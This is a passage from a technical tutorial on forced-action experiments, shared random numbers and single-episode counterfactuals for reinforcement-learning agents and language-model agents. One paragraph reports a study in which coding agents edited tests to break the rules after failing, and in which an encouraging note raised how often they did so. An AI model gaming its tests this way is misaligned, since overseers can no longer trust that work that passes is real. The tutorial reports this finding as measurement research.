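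If an agent receives its previous action as an input, the experimenter must decide whether to supply the forced action or the one the network chose. The forced action is usually right, because during training this input matched the action that the environment received. Supplying the chosen action would give the network a record of three moves to the right while its observations showed it moving left. That could not have happened in training, because slips in the grid only go sideways. But running both versions shows how much the agent relies on this input. If its later behaviour is the same either way, the input probably has little influence in this situation.

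If the agent's input is a stack of recent frames, the experimenter has to save the stack along with the game state. The Amidar agents received the current frame and the three before it, so frames from the forced steps stayed in their input until they had taken three actions of their own. Code that fills the stack with four copies of the current frame after a restore would make moving enemies look stationary to the agent.

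A ten-step prefix uses up ten steps of the time limit, leaving the agent less time to recover. The snapshot must also include the step counter, or a restored branch will run longer than the original. Counting rewards from the same step in both branches at least gives them equal time.

Many environments start a new episode automatically when one ends, so a branch can collect rewards that belong to the next episode. Admoni and colleagues found this error in their own results for DoorKey, a small grid in which the agent has to unlock a door. Episodes lasted about 23 steps and branches ran for 15, so most branches continued into a new episode. The average difference between the best branch's return and the mean was 2.19 instead of about 0.02. They fixed this by setting all rewards after the episode ended to zero.

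After the handover point, the agent can sample its actions from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable action, called a *greedy* continuation. If the policy turns back from the corner with probability 0.6, the agent turns back in about 60 percent of sampled runs and in all greedy ones. Greedy continuations are easier to compare but can make a slight preference look like a fixed rule. The experimenter should normally use the agent's usual method, and must use the same method in the control branch.

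### What a snapshot has to contain

A snapshot has to contain everything that can affect the next step. This information is often spread across several programs, as it is in the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that runs dozens of Atari games for research.

*Atari Environments*, the documentation of a package that connects the platform to other reinforcement-learning software, describes a function, clone_state, that copies the emulator's state. It copies the random number generator too only if the include_rng option is turned on, and the option is off by default. The documentation warns that restoring a copy without the generator does not recreate an identical environment. With the default setting, two branches may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the forced actions.

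Even with the option switched on, the snapshot may be incomplete. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, the package seeds two generators, the emulator's own and one used when the number of frames per action is random. The second generator is outside the emulator, so the experimenter has to save it separately.

The platform can also override the forced actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommended a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. If this happens with probability 0.25 at each step, a prefix of three actions, each different from the one before, goes through as planned in only 42 percent of runs (0.75³). The previous action also becomes part of the environment's state, so the snapshot must include it.

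The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* strongly encourages researchers to keep the default level of randomness and to report the setting. Switching off the repeats would make forced actions reliable, but the environment would then behave differently from the one the agent trained in. The same page describes an option that limits the agent to the actions a game needs. Programs refer to actions by number, and the same number can represent different moves in different action sets, so the experimenter should record which move each forced action represents.

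Some newer environments make randomness easier to control. Craftax, the survival game that Admoni and colleagues used for most of their experiments, runs on JAX, a numerical library. In JAX, a program passes a random key to each function that needs random numbers, and the same key always gives the same numbers. There is no shared random number generator changing in the background, so the experimenter can copy the game state and choose each branch's keys separately.

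For a language model that uses software tools, the environment may be a database or a whole file system. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restore such environments from database snapshots, file-system images or containers (isolated copies of a software system). They also restore the messages so far and the list of available tools. The model computes its next action from the messages, so they serve the same purpose as a hidden state.

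### The basic check

Before trying any new prefix, the experimenter should check that the code can reproduce a recorded run. This takes two tests, both starting from the snapshot with every random generator restored to its saved state. In the first, the agent plays freely throughout. In the second, the experimenter forces the agent's own recorded actions for the first k steps and then hands back control. Both must match the recorded run at every step, including the steps after the handover.

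If the free run does not match the recorded run, the snapshot is probably incomplete. If only the forced run does not match, the override is changing something besides the action, often because the code skips sampling from the policy during forced steps. Suppose the policy and the slippery floor share one random number generator, whose next numbers are 0.62 and 0.03, and the agent slips if the floor's number is below 0.1. In the recorded run, the policy used 0.62 to sample its action and the floor used 0.03, so the agent slipped. If the forced run does not sample an action, the floor uses 0.62 and the agent does not slip. Using separate generators for the policy and the environment prevents this.

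Code can pass both tests and still contain errors. The tests cannot detect, for example, whether the code wrongly supplies the network's chosen action as the previous-action input instead of the forced one, because the two actions are identical in both tests. The experimenter should also force one action that the agent would not have chosen and check what the network receives at the next step.

Exact agreement is not always possible. Admoni and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to judge branches, and its answers to identical requests varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random sampling. Yuan and colleagues ignore timestamps and temporary identifiers when checking whether a replayed task has reached the same final state, since these can change without affecting the task.

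Even when runs cannot match exactly, their average returns should still match. In Craftax, Admoni and colleagues created branches as usual but continued from one chosen at random, which should not affect the average return. The agent averaged 32.00 with this procedure and 32.09 without branching. This is good evidence that saving and restoring did not disturb the game much, although an average would not reveal errors that cancel out.

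### Where to allow randomness

Yuan et al. and Admoni et al. both return to a saved state and try several continuations, but they introduce randomness at different points. Yuan et al. use the branches to produce training data for a language model, and Admoni et al. use them to get better results from a policy they cannot retrain. Neither design is a forced-action experiment.

In Davinci-Tool, the model first attempts a task greedily while the system saves the state before each decision. The system then returns to as many as ten of these points and compares the original decision with two alternatives sampled at temperature 1.0, which draws from the model's ordinary probabilities. Every branch then continues greedily to the end of the task, and a program checks whether the task succeeded. Each task therefore needs at most 21 runs, the original and two more for each of the ten points. Yuan and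 colleagues kept the 1,150 pairs in which one decision led to success and the other to failure.

This design allows randomness only at the fork, so if the tools and the greedy continuation behave the same way every time, any difference in outcome must come from the decision. But the result applies only to the greedy continuation, and a decision that fails there might succeed in most sampled continuations. The pairs also can't show how often a single decision changes the outcome, because they leave out every point where all three decisions led to the same result.

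Branch-and-Commit gives each continuation its own seed. In the main Craftax experiment, the system sampled seven continuations of 20 steps from the saved state, chose one, and resumed the game from the end of that continuation. Continuations could differ because of their actions or because of luck, and luck mattered far more. With the stronger of the two policies that Admoni and colleagues tested, all seven continuations began with the same action in 84.9 percent of cases. Differences between first actions accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variance in return.

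The researchers then gave all seven branches the same environmental randomness but still sampled the policy's actions independently. The average difference between the best return and the mean fell from 0.455 to 0.142. The remaining difference came from the different actions the policy sampled during the 20 steps. Sharing the policy's randomness as well would have made all seven branches identical.

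Independent seeds work well when the experimenter averages over many runs, because they show the range of outcomes the agent would face. With only one forced branch and one control branch, they give weak evidence, since any difference may be luck. The Davinci-Tool design can give a clear answer from one pair of runs, but only for a greedy agent in a repeatable environment. The pseudocode above is a compromise that allows chance events throughout each run, uses the same seed for the forced and control branches, and repeats the comparison with many seeds.

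The experimenter should also keep every branch, not just the best. Choosing among seven continuations raised the average return in Craftax by 12.8 percent without changing the policy. Reporting only the most successful forced branches would similarly make an agent look better at recovering than it is.

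## Measuring the effect when outcomes are random

A forced run and a control run can differ by luck alone. In the grid, an unforced agent that takes the right-hand route needs 11.2 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so two such runs often differ by a step or more. Experimenters therefore usually do many runs and estimate an *average effect*, the difference in expected outcome between the forced and control branches. They have to choose which outcome to average and how many runs to do.

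### Four outcome measures

The most common measure is the difference in return:

E[G | do(prefix), then follow the policy] − E[G | follow the policy]

If the prefix is a single action a in state s, this equals the *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the action value and V(s) is the expected return from s when the agent makes all its own choices. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, interpret the advantage as the causal effect of the action on the expected return. They can estimate it without forcing actions because they assume that the agent observes the full state, so nothing hidden can influence both the action and the return.

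In the grid, forcing one move left from the start cell adds exactly 2 steps on average for the agent with the right-hand habit, one for the forced move and one for undoing it. It adds no steps for the agent that takes the shorter route, because the two routes are equally long. The difference in return for this agent is therefore zero, even though its whole route has changed.

The baseline V(s) includes the runs in which the agent would have chosen the forced action anyway. For an agent that goes left half the time and right half the time, Q(s, left) − V(s) is only half the difference between Q(s, left) and Q(s, right). Forcing right in the comparison branch measures the full difference.

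Rewards collected long after the forced action can add noise without adding information. Pan and colleagues prove that the advantage depends only on rewards up to the point where the action no longer affects the expected value of the agent's state. That point can come sooner if almost every run passes through the same doorway, but it may never come in an environment that branches like a tree.

Another measure is the difference in the probability of an end point, such as reaching the cheese or the top right corner in a maze. It is useful for studying what the agent pursues, but it doesn't capture the route or the time taken. It can also need far more runs. Fewer than ten runs per branch would usually be enough to detect the 2 steps the habitual agent loses, whereas detecting a drop in success rate from 0.90 to 0.80 would take about 200.

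The experimenter can also count the steps from the handover point until the agent rejoins its usual path. Some runs never rejoin it, and leaving them out makes recovery look faster than it is. It is safer to report the share of all runs that have rejoined after a given number of steps. A quick return is not necessarily good, since the usual path may no longer be the best one.

The rate of disagreement is the share of steps after the handover at which the two branches take different actions. It gives harmless and disastrous differences the same weight. It also doesn't separate differences in the agent's rule from differences in its position, because an agent following the same rule will still act differently in different cells. The experimenter can compare the rules themselves by comparing action probabilities in states that both branches visit.

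The table gives all four measures for three forced moves left, in runs without slips.

| Measure | Agent that takes the shorter route | Agent that returns to its usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in return | 0 | −6 |
| Difference in probability of reaching the exit | 0 | 0 |
| Steps until back on the usual path | 7 (at the exit) | 3 |
| Disagreement over the next seven steps | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

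The agent on the right rejoins its usual path sooner and has the worse return. Measuring only the probability of reaching the exit would suggest that the forced moves had no effect on either agent.

### What slips do to a fixed list of moves

With a fixed list, the experimenter controls the actions but not the state in which the agent takes over. In the grid, the probability that none of k forced moves slips is 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.59 for 5 moves, 0.35 for 10 and 0.12 for 20.

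An early slip can also change what the later moves do. Suppose the list is three moves left and two up, which should leave the agent two cells above the bottom left corner. It ends there in 59 percent of runs and one cell lower in another 11 percent. In 28 percent it ends in the bottom row outside the corner, usually because it slipped on the way left and the block then stopped it from moving up.

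For a memoryless agent that observes the full state, the expected return after the handover is an average over all these cells:

E[return after handover | do(prefix)] = Σₛ P(Sₖ = s | do(prefix)) · V(s)

The comparison with control runs is still valid, but it measures the effect of the list of moves, not how the agent behaves from the cell the experimenter had in mind. An effect of zero could mean that the agent does equally well from every cell, or that gains from some cells cancel losses from others.

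A shorter prefix reduces the spread of states, but it may leave the agent so close to its usual path that competing explanations predict the same behaviour. Forcing actions by a rule, such as "left until the corner, then up twice", fixes the cell where the agent takes over, but not the time. In a harder environment, some runs may never reach that cell. The rule also requires access to the agent's position.

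Another option is to keep the fixed list and group runs by their state at the handover point. This works for a memoryless agent if all runs in a group share the full state. After a list of twenty moves, though, only about 120 of a thousand runs would be free of slips.

Grouping can also introduce selection bias. Suppose the floor's slip probability is 0.02 in half the episodes and 0.18 in the other half. The average is 0.10 over all episodes but only 0.043 over runs in which all ten forced moves succeeded, because most of those runs took place on the less slippery floor. Comparing this group with all the control runs would make the agent seem to do better after the prefix than it really does. A fairer comparison would use only control runs whose first ten moves also succeeded.

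### How many runs

Suppose that the agent succeeds in 90 percent of control runs and 80 percent of forced runs. The experimenter wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent *power*) with a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no difference. If all runs are independent, each branch needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

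runs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power. The middle term is the sum of the variances of the two outcomes. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs.

These runs must be independent samples of whatever the experimenter wants to draw a conclusion about. If all 196 start from one saved state, the result applies only to that state. Ten runs from each of twenty saved states are not the same as 200 independent runs, because runs from the same state tend to resemble each other. A simple solution is to calculate one average difference per saved state and treat the twenty averages as the data.

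### Sharing the noise

Using the same random draws in both branches can reduce the number of runs needed. Ng and Jordan (2013) compared policies this way in *PEGASUS*. They drew lists of random numbers in advance, like the list that decides the slips in the grid, and tested every policy on the same lists, so no policy could look better because it had drawn luckier numbers.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the estimated effect from M pairs of runs, where Y⁽¹⁾ is the outcome with the intervention and Y⁽⁰⁾ the outcome without it:

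Var(estimated effect) = [Var(Y⁽¹⁾) + Var(Y⁽⁰⁾) − 2 Cov(Y⁽¹⁾, Y⁽⁰⁾)] / M

The covariance is zero for independent runs. If shared noise makes the two branches tend to succeed or fail together, the covariance is positive and the estimate becomes more precise.

Suppose that in the example above both branches succeed in 79 percent of pairs, both fail in 9 percent, only the control branch succeeds in 11 percent, and only the forced branch succeeds in 1 percent. The success rates are still 0.90 and 0.80, but the covariance is 0.79 − 0.72 = 0.07, so the variance per pair falls from 0.25 to 0.11. About 86 pairs are then enough, or 172 runs instead of 392. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ, needs slightly more, about 92. The experimenter will not know these percentages in advance and should estimate them from a small pilot.

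The number of runs saved depends on how much of the randomness the branches can share. When Admoni and colleagues gave all seven Craftax branches the same random draws for the environment, the proportion of saved states from which every branch earned the same return rose from 58.5 to 84.8 percent. A forced-action experiment can also use the same random draws for the policy in every branch, because the forced actions keep the branches distinct. The same approach can work for language models, which generate text by random sampling. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that using the same source of randomness for different models can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them on benchmarks.

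### When one action shifts every later draw

Two branches with the same seed stop using the same random numbers at the same steps if one of them skips a draw. Faulty override code can cause this, and so can the forced action itself. Suppose a version of the grid has a waiting action, and the program draws a number only when the agent tries to move. With the numbers 0.62, 0.03 and 0.48, the control branch slips at the second step. If the experimenter forces the agent to wait at the first step, the forced branch uses 0.62 at the second step and slips at the third, and every later slip also comes one step late.

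Buffalo and colleagues describe the same failure in simulated epidemics. In their example, the program draws a random number to decide whether person 1 is infected and, if so, another to set the incubation time. The next number decides whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw and person 2 receives a different number. The vaccination can then change whether person 2 falls ill, even though it had no real influence on person 2.

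This does not bias the average effect, because each branch still has the correct distribution of outcomes. But the experimenter loses the precision gained from pairing. The covariance can become negative, which makes paired runs less precise than independent ones. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.80, the worst possible pairing would need about 228 pairs. Claims about single runs are affected more, because they depend on each event receiving the same draw in both branches.

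Giving the policy and the environment separate random generators solves part of the problem, but an extra draw can still shift later draws from the same generator. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, gave each type of decision its own generator. At each time step they moved the generator to a position determined by that step and allowed at most one call, which produced a list of numbers in which each simulated person had a fixed place. An extra draw at one step therefore cannot shift the random numbers used at the next.

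They compared this method with the usual practice of giving both simulations the same seed and a single generator. For a programme to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth, the new method needed 38 times fewer simulations for the same precision when the programme reached 10 percent of women, and 3 times fewer when it reached 90 percent. For infections averted by an HIV prevention programme, it needed 24 times fewer after 5 years but only 1.4 times fewer after 50. These figures come from disease models and may not carry over to trained agents, but the advantage will probably still shrink with larger effects and longer runs, because both leave the two branches with less in common.

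Buffalo and colleagues recommend calculating each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event. In the grid, the label could be "slip, step 7". The event then gets the same number no matter how many others the program has used. To test for misaligned draws, they suggest a placebo, a change to the program that adds random draws but should have no other effect. For a forced-action experiment, the placebo could be a run that forces the agent's own actions and draws one unused number at each forced step. If the run changes, the draws are misaligned, but an unchanged run does not rule out problems that this placebo cannot reveal.

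The experimenter must also decide which events count as the same in both branches. Labelling events by time step makes the floor slip at the same steps in both branches, wherever the agent is. The experimenter could instead label each event by the cell and the number of times the agent has tried to leave it. An agent that returns to the right-hand route after three forced moves left would then slip in the same places along that route as in the control branch, so the difference in return would mostly reflect the detour. Both schemes give a correct average effect as long as no two events in a run share a random number.

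### Branches that meet stay together

Shared noise can also put a limit on how long a forced prefix matters. Sixta, Rosenthal and Brown (2023), in *Estimating MCMC convergence rates using common random number simulations*, study two copies of a random process that start in different states but use the same random draws. For a memoryless agent, each step has the form

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, uₜ)

where f combines the policy with the environment's response, and uₜ contains all the random numbers for step t. After the handover, both branches use the same f and the same uₜ. If they are ever in the same state at the same step, their next states must also be equal, and so must all the states after that.

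Let T be the step at which the branches meet, and let E be any event that depends only on what happens from step t onwards. The two branches can differ over E only if they have not met by step t, which gives

|P(E | forced) − P(E | control)| ≤ P(T > t)

This is a form of the *coupling inequality*. As *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* states it, the distance between two probability distributions is at most the probability that two variables drawn from them are unequal.

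For example, suppose the grid has no exit, and at every step there is a 5 percent chance that a trapdoor sends the agent back to the start, wherever it is. With shared noise, both branches fall through the trapdoor at the same step and follow the same path from then on. The probability that they have not met after n steps is at most 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.08 after 50. So from 50 steps after the handover, the forced moves can change the probability of any later event by at most 8 percentage points.

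The experimenter estimates P(T > t) from the share of pairs that have not met by step t. If all 200 pairs have met by then, P(T > t) is below about 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

Shared noise can keep branches apart, so a failure to meet is not evidence of a lasting effect. If an agent makes three forced moves left without slipping and then goes back to the right-hand route, it is six steps behind its control branch. Both branches slip at the same moments, so the gap hardly changes, and they usually meet only when the forced branch reaches the exit, where the control branch has already finished. By then the forced moves have long stopped affecting the agent's choice of direction. The branches might have met sooner with independent noise, so the limit from shared noise can be much too high.

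The random numbers must also be fresh at each step. *Segregating Markov chains* (2015) describes unusual processes in which two copies can be made to meet with certainty although their probability distributions never converge. That cannot happen when both copies receive the same new draws at every step, independent of all earlier events. Labels based on the cell and the number of attempts do not meet this condition, because two branches in the same cell may have tried to leave it a different number of times. They would then receive different numbers and could separate again.

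The argument applies to the full state, including any step counter or trail left in the environment. For a recurrent agent, the full state also includes the hidden state, which may never match exactly between branches. Shared noise can therefore test for memory. If both branches reach the same complete environment state, their random draws are aligned by step, and they still separate later, the agent must have carried something over from before they reached that state.

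### Randomising within a single run

Researchers cannot always restore a snapshot, for instance when an agent deals with live customers or outside software. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose a design that works without restoring one. At each decision that meets a criterion set in advance, the researchers record everything so far, including the action the agent has just proposed, and then decide at random whether to intervene. The agent continues either way, and the next such decision gets a new random assignment. One run can therefore provide evidence about many decisions.

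Their interventions are reviews and feedback, not forced actions. In two of their three benchmarks, another language model checks the agent's proposed tool use and may approve it, replace it or reply with a question. The third adds a written note to the feedback on failed code. The results therefore show the effect of reviewing the agent's actions or giving it feedback, which can differ from the effect of forcing its next action. For example, a review that approves the proposal leaves the action unchanged. The same design could measure the effect of forced actions if the agent were randomly assigned to take either its own action or a prescribed one.

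For a decision with recorded history h, they define the effect as

b(h; ρ) = E[Yₜ(1; ρ) − Yₜ(0; ρ) | Hₜ = h]

Yₜ(1; ρ) is the final outcome with an intervention at decision t, and Yₜ(0; ρ) is the final outcome without one. The rule ρ determines whether there are interventions at later decisions. This rule matters because a review may achieve little if a later one would have caught the same mistake.

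The easiest case is the one in which later interventions remain random. The effect is then the difference between the average outcome with and without the intervention, among decisions with the same history. Since histories rarely repeat exactly, Sawarni and colleagues calculate a score for each decision and average the scores within a group, such as all proposals to cancel an order:

D = m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀)

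Here m₁ and m₀ are a statistical model's predictions of the outcome with and without the intervention, Y is the actual outcome, A is 1 if the intervention took place and 0 if not, and e is the probability of intervening, set to 0.5.

Better predictions make this estimate less noisy, but wrong predictions do not bias it. Suppose the model predicts success rates of 0.7 with a review and 0.6 without, and the true rates are 0.8 and 0.6. The average score is 0.1 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.3 for reviewed decisions and 0.1 for the others. The overall average is 0.2, which is the true effect.

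The design rests on four assumptions:

- The observed run is the one that would follow from the interventions actually assigned.
- Each assignment is independent of the possible future outcomes, given the recorded history. Randomisation guarantees this.
- Every assignment that the comparison needs has some chance of occurring.
- Interventions in one run do not affect other runs.

Nothing here requires the Markov assumption or access to the agent's internal state, so the design works for agents with memory.

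The effect of a single intervention with none afterwards is harder to estimate. If ten more decisions follow, only about one run in a thousand will have no later intervention. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect varies with the history and use the model to correct for later interventions. This correction can be wrong if the model is wrong. To check it, they estimated the gain from nine rules of the form "review every proposal of this type and no others" in a simulated shop where the agent handles customers' orders. They also ran each rule directly in 456 further episodes. The direct estimate fell inside the model's 95 percent interval for eight of the nine rules.

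In the shop, reviews improved the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 nano, with clear effects for cancelling orders and changing items but not for changing payments. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls to a tool that constructs timestamps raised the agent's score by an estimated 6.9 points (95 percent interval 1.2 to 12.6). That interval is not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Sawarni and colleagues reported on 49 overlapping groups in this environment, and if reviews had no effect, about two or three of the intervals would exclude zero by chance. They recommend confirming promising results in a separate trial.

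The third benchmark gave a coding agent up to six attempts at each problem, and some problems had contradictory tests. After a failed attempt, the agent received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. When at least 80 percent of the tests were passing, the encouraging note raised the probability of a violation by 5.7 percentage points (interval 2.3 to 9.2). When fewer than half were passing, the increase was 0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2). The effect also seemed larger after the fifth failure (9.4 points) than after the first (3.3 points), but those intervals overlap. Only runs that failed five times count towards the later figure, so the difference may partly reflect which problems and runs got that far.

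The design is less precise than pairing branches. Even with 1,218 episodes, the interval for the effect after the fifth failure was 13 percentage points wide. An experimenter who can restore snapshots and align the random draws can often use paired branches to answer a question about a single decision with fewer runs.

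## Asking what would have happened in one particular episode

Suppose the agent in the grid goes right at the start and takes twelve steps to reach the exit, because it slipped at steps 3 and 8. The number of steps that same run would have taken if the agent had gone left at the start is a *single-episode counterfactual*.

If the episode is rerun with a forced move left and fresh random numbers, the slips will be unrelated to those in the original twelve-step run. An agent that takes the shorter route would continue up the left-hand side and need 11.2 steps on average. A thousand new runs would measure the average effect precisely, but they would not show what would have happened in the original run.

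### Infer the noise, change the action, replay

A counterfactual takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise, meaning the random numbers behind the observed run, as far as the record allows.
2. Change the action and leave the rest of the environment as it was.
3. Replay the run with the inferred noise.

In the grid, the recorded positions show that the agent stayed in place at steps 3 and 8 and moved as intended at the other ten. If one number per step determines whether the agent slips, the numbers for steps 3 and 8 were below 0.1 and the others were not. The replay can be run without knowing their exact values. In the replay, after a forced move left, the agent slips into a wall at steps 3 and 8 again and reaches the exit in twelve steps.

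Many values of the noise are often consistent with the record but would lead to different replays. The experimenter then gives each value a probability based on how well it explains the observed run, so the answer is also a probability. If the policy picks its actions at random, the experimenter must treat its random numbers the same way.

### When a simulator has saved its noise

The first step is unnecessary if the simulator stores its random seed. The experimenter restores the seed, forces the new action and runs the episode once. That single run gives the exact answer, whereas estimating an average effect may take hundreds of runs.

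The answer still depends on how the programmer coded the random draws for slips. If the program labels the draws by time step, the left-hand run takes twelve steps. If it labels them by cell and attempt, the left-hand route uses draws that played no part in the observed run, except the one for the start cell. The replay could then take ten steps or fifteen, and would average about 11.1 over all the seeds that fit the observed run. Both programs produce ordinary runs with the same probabilities and give the same average effects.

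Each answer is correct for its own program if the agent exists only in the simulator. If the simulator represents a real floor, an answer is correct only if real slips work the way the program's slips do. Labels by step would suit a tremor that shakes the whole floor at once, and labels by cell would suit wet patches.

Real-world logs don't include a random seed, so the experimenter has to infer the noise from an assumed model of how chance produces each outcome. Oberst and Sontag (2019) showed in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that this assumption can affect the answer even when every transition probability is known.

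### The same success rates with different answers

An agent has to cross a yard by one of two routes. The right-hand route succeeds with probability 0.6 and the left-hand route with probability 0.8. The agent took the right-hand route and failed. What is the probability that the left-hand route would have succeeded in that episode?

Suppose only the wind matters, and its strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The right-hand route fails when the wind is above 0.6, and the more sheltered left-hand route fails when it is above 0.8. A failure on the right means the wind was between 0.6 and 1, so the left-hand route would have succeeded in half of such cases.

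Now suppose that only a guard can make a route fail. The guard blocks the right-hand route in 40 percent of episodes, the left-hand route in 20 percent, and neither in the rest. If the agent fails on the right, the guard was there, so the left-hand route would certainly have succeeded in that episode.

| | Wind | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes would succeed | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Only the right-hand route would succeed | 0 | 0.2 |
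| Only the left-hand route would succeed | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither would succeed | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability that left would have succeeded, given a failure on the right | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 |

In both columns the right-hand route succeeds with probability 0.6 and the left-hand route with probability 0.8, so the answer must lie between 0.5 and 1. To see why, let x be the probability that only the left-hand route would succeed. Both routes would succeed with probability at most 0.6, so x is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The right-hand route fails with probability 0.4, so x is at most 0.4. The answer is x divided by the probability that the right-hand route fails, which gives the range from 0.5 to 1. Every value in that range is possible. For example, the answer would be 0.8 if separate random numbers decided the two routes.

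This is called *non-identifiability*, meaning that no amount of this data can determine the answer. Forcing each route a million times would establish the 0.6 and the 0.8, but each episode shows the outcome of only one route, and the answer depends on how the two outcomes are related. This relationship affects only the precision of the estimate when an experimenter runs two branches with shared noise to reduce variance, but it determines the answer for a single episode. More detailed records could help, since a log of the wind speed or the guard's position would show which column applies.

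### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag assume a particular way for chance to produce each outcome:

next state = the j with the largest value of log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ

Each possible next state j gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random bonus gⱼ, and the state with the highest score occurs. The bonuses are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, which a program can sample as gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. With the Gumbel distribution, each state occurs with exactly its given probability, so the model can reproduce any set of transition probabilities.

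A counterfactual keeps the same bonuses but uses the new action's probabilities. The simplest way to infer the bonuses is to draw many sets and discard those that would not have produced the observed outcome. Replaying the new action with the remaining sets gives the counterfactual outcomes.

The motivation for the model is a condition called *counterfactual stability*. Suppose that outcome i occurred, with probability pᵢ under the action taken and pᵢ′ under the alternative. Stability requires that the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

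pⱼ′ / pⱼ > pᵢ′ / pᵢ

In other words, the outcome changes only to something that the new action has made relatively more likely.

A common way to code a random draw breaks this stability rule. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under the alternative. The program lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number falls. Outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, that part of the line belongs to outcome 3, so the replay gives outcome 3. Stability rules out that result, because outcome 3 has become less likely and outcome 2 has not. The replay also depends on the order of the list. If the programmer had put outcome 4 before outcome 3, it would have given outcome 4. The Gumbel-max model gives outcome 2 again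 with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

In the yard, changing from the right-hand route to the left-hand one multiplies the probability of success by 1.33 and halves the probability of failure. By stability, any episode that succeeded on the right would also have succeeded on the left. This puts a zero in the table's second row, which leaves only the wind column, so the answer is 0.5. The formula gives the same result. The right-hand route fails when the success bonus minus the failure bonus is below −0.41, which has probability 0.4. The left-hand route fails when this difference is below −1.39, which has probability 0.2. Half of the episodes that failed on the right would therefore also have failed on the left.

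The 0.5 follows from the stability assumption and is not a finding about the episode. If a guard caused the failure, the true answer is 1, but the Gumbel-max model still gives 0.5. Stability is plausible when the same difficulty affects both actions and one works better against it, but much less plausible when a hazard can affect one action or the other. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test the assumption.

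Getting the average right is not evidence for the model either, because both columns give the same average. In the wind column, the left-hand route would have succeeded in half of the failed episodes and all of the successful ones, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. In the guard column, it would have succeeded in all of the failed episodes and two thirds of the successful ones, which also gives 0.8.

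A doubtful counterfactual can still be useful for finding errors. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a good treatment policy. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. Standard estimates from the records made the new policy look better than the original, though it was worse. According to the Gumbel-max model, in 10 percent of the records the patient died but would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five replays ended with the patient going home. The replays were too optimistic because the learned model did not include glucose. A doctor who checked this patient's chart could have found the mistake.

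### Searching for a better sequence of actions

So far, the alternative action has been given in advance. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, instead take one observed run and search for the sequence of actions that would have led to the best outcome while differing from the observed sequence in only a few actions.

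They first use the Gumbel-max model to work out the counterfactual probability P̃ of every transition at every step, given what happened at that step in the observed run. They then work backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with at most c changes left, and let a be the action in the observed run at that step. The choice is between keeping a and spending a change on another action a′:

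- keep: R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
- change: R(s, a′) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a′) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

The sums run over all possible next states s′, and h(s, r, c) is the larger of the first value and the best of the second. When no changes are left, h is the first value. The result is a rule rather than a fixed list of actions, because the inferred noise usually leaves some uncertainty about which states the agent would have reached.

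Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this to records of 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, each with 10 to 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the session's theme, from a list of eleven. With up to three changes of theme, the expected outcome improved only slightly for most patients, but by more than 3 percent for a fifth of patients and by 9.5 percent for one. The search mostly replaced sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the time the patient's depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found these changes sensible.

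These improvements can never be negative, since the search can always keep the observed actions. The search also uses some information about the luck in that particular run that the therapist could not have had. The transition probabilities are rough, because they are estimated from at most 1,460 sessions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that how useful the results are depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

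An experimenter who has a simulator and its saved noise can, unlike a therapist, check such a suggestion directly by rerunning the original episode with the suggested actions forced.

### How the observed run loses its influence

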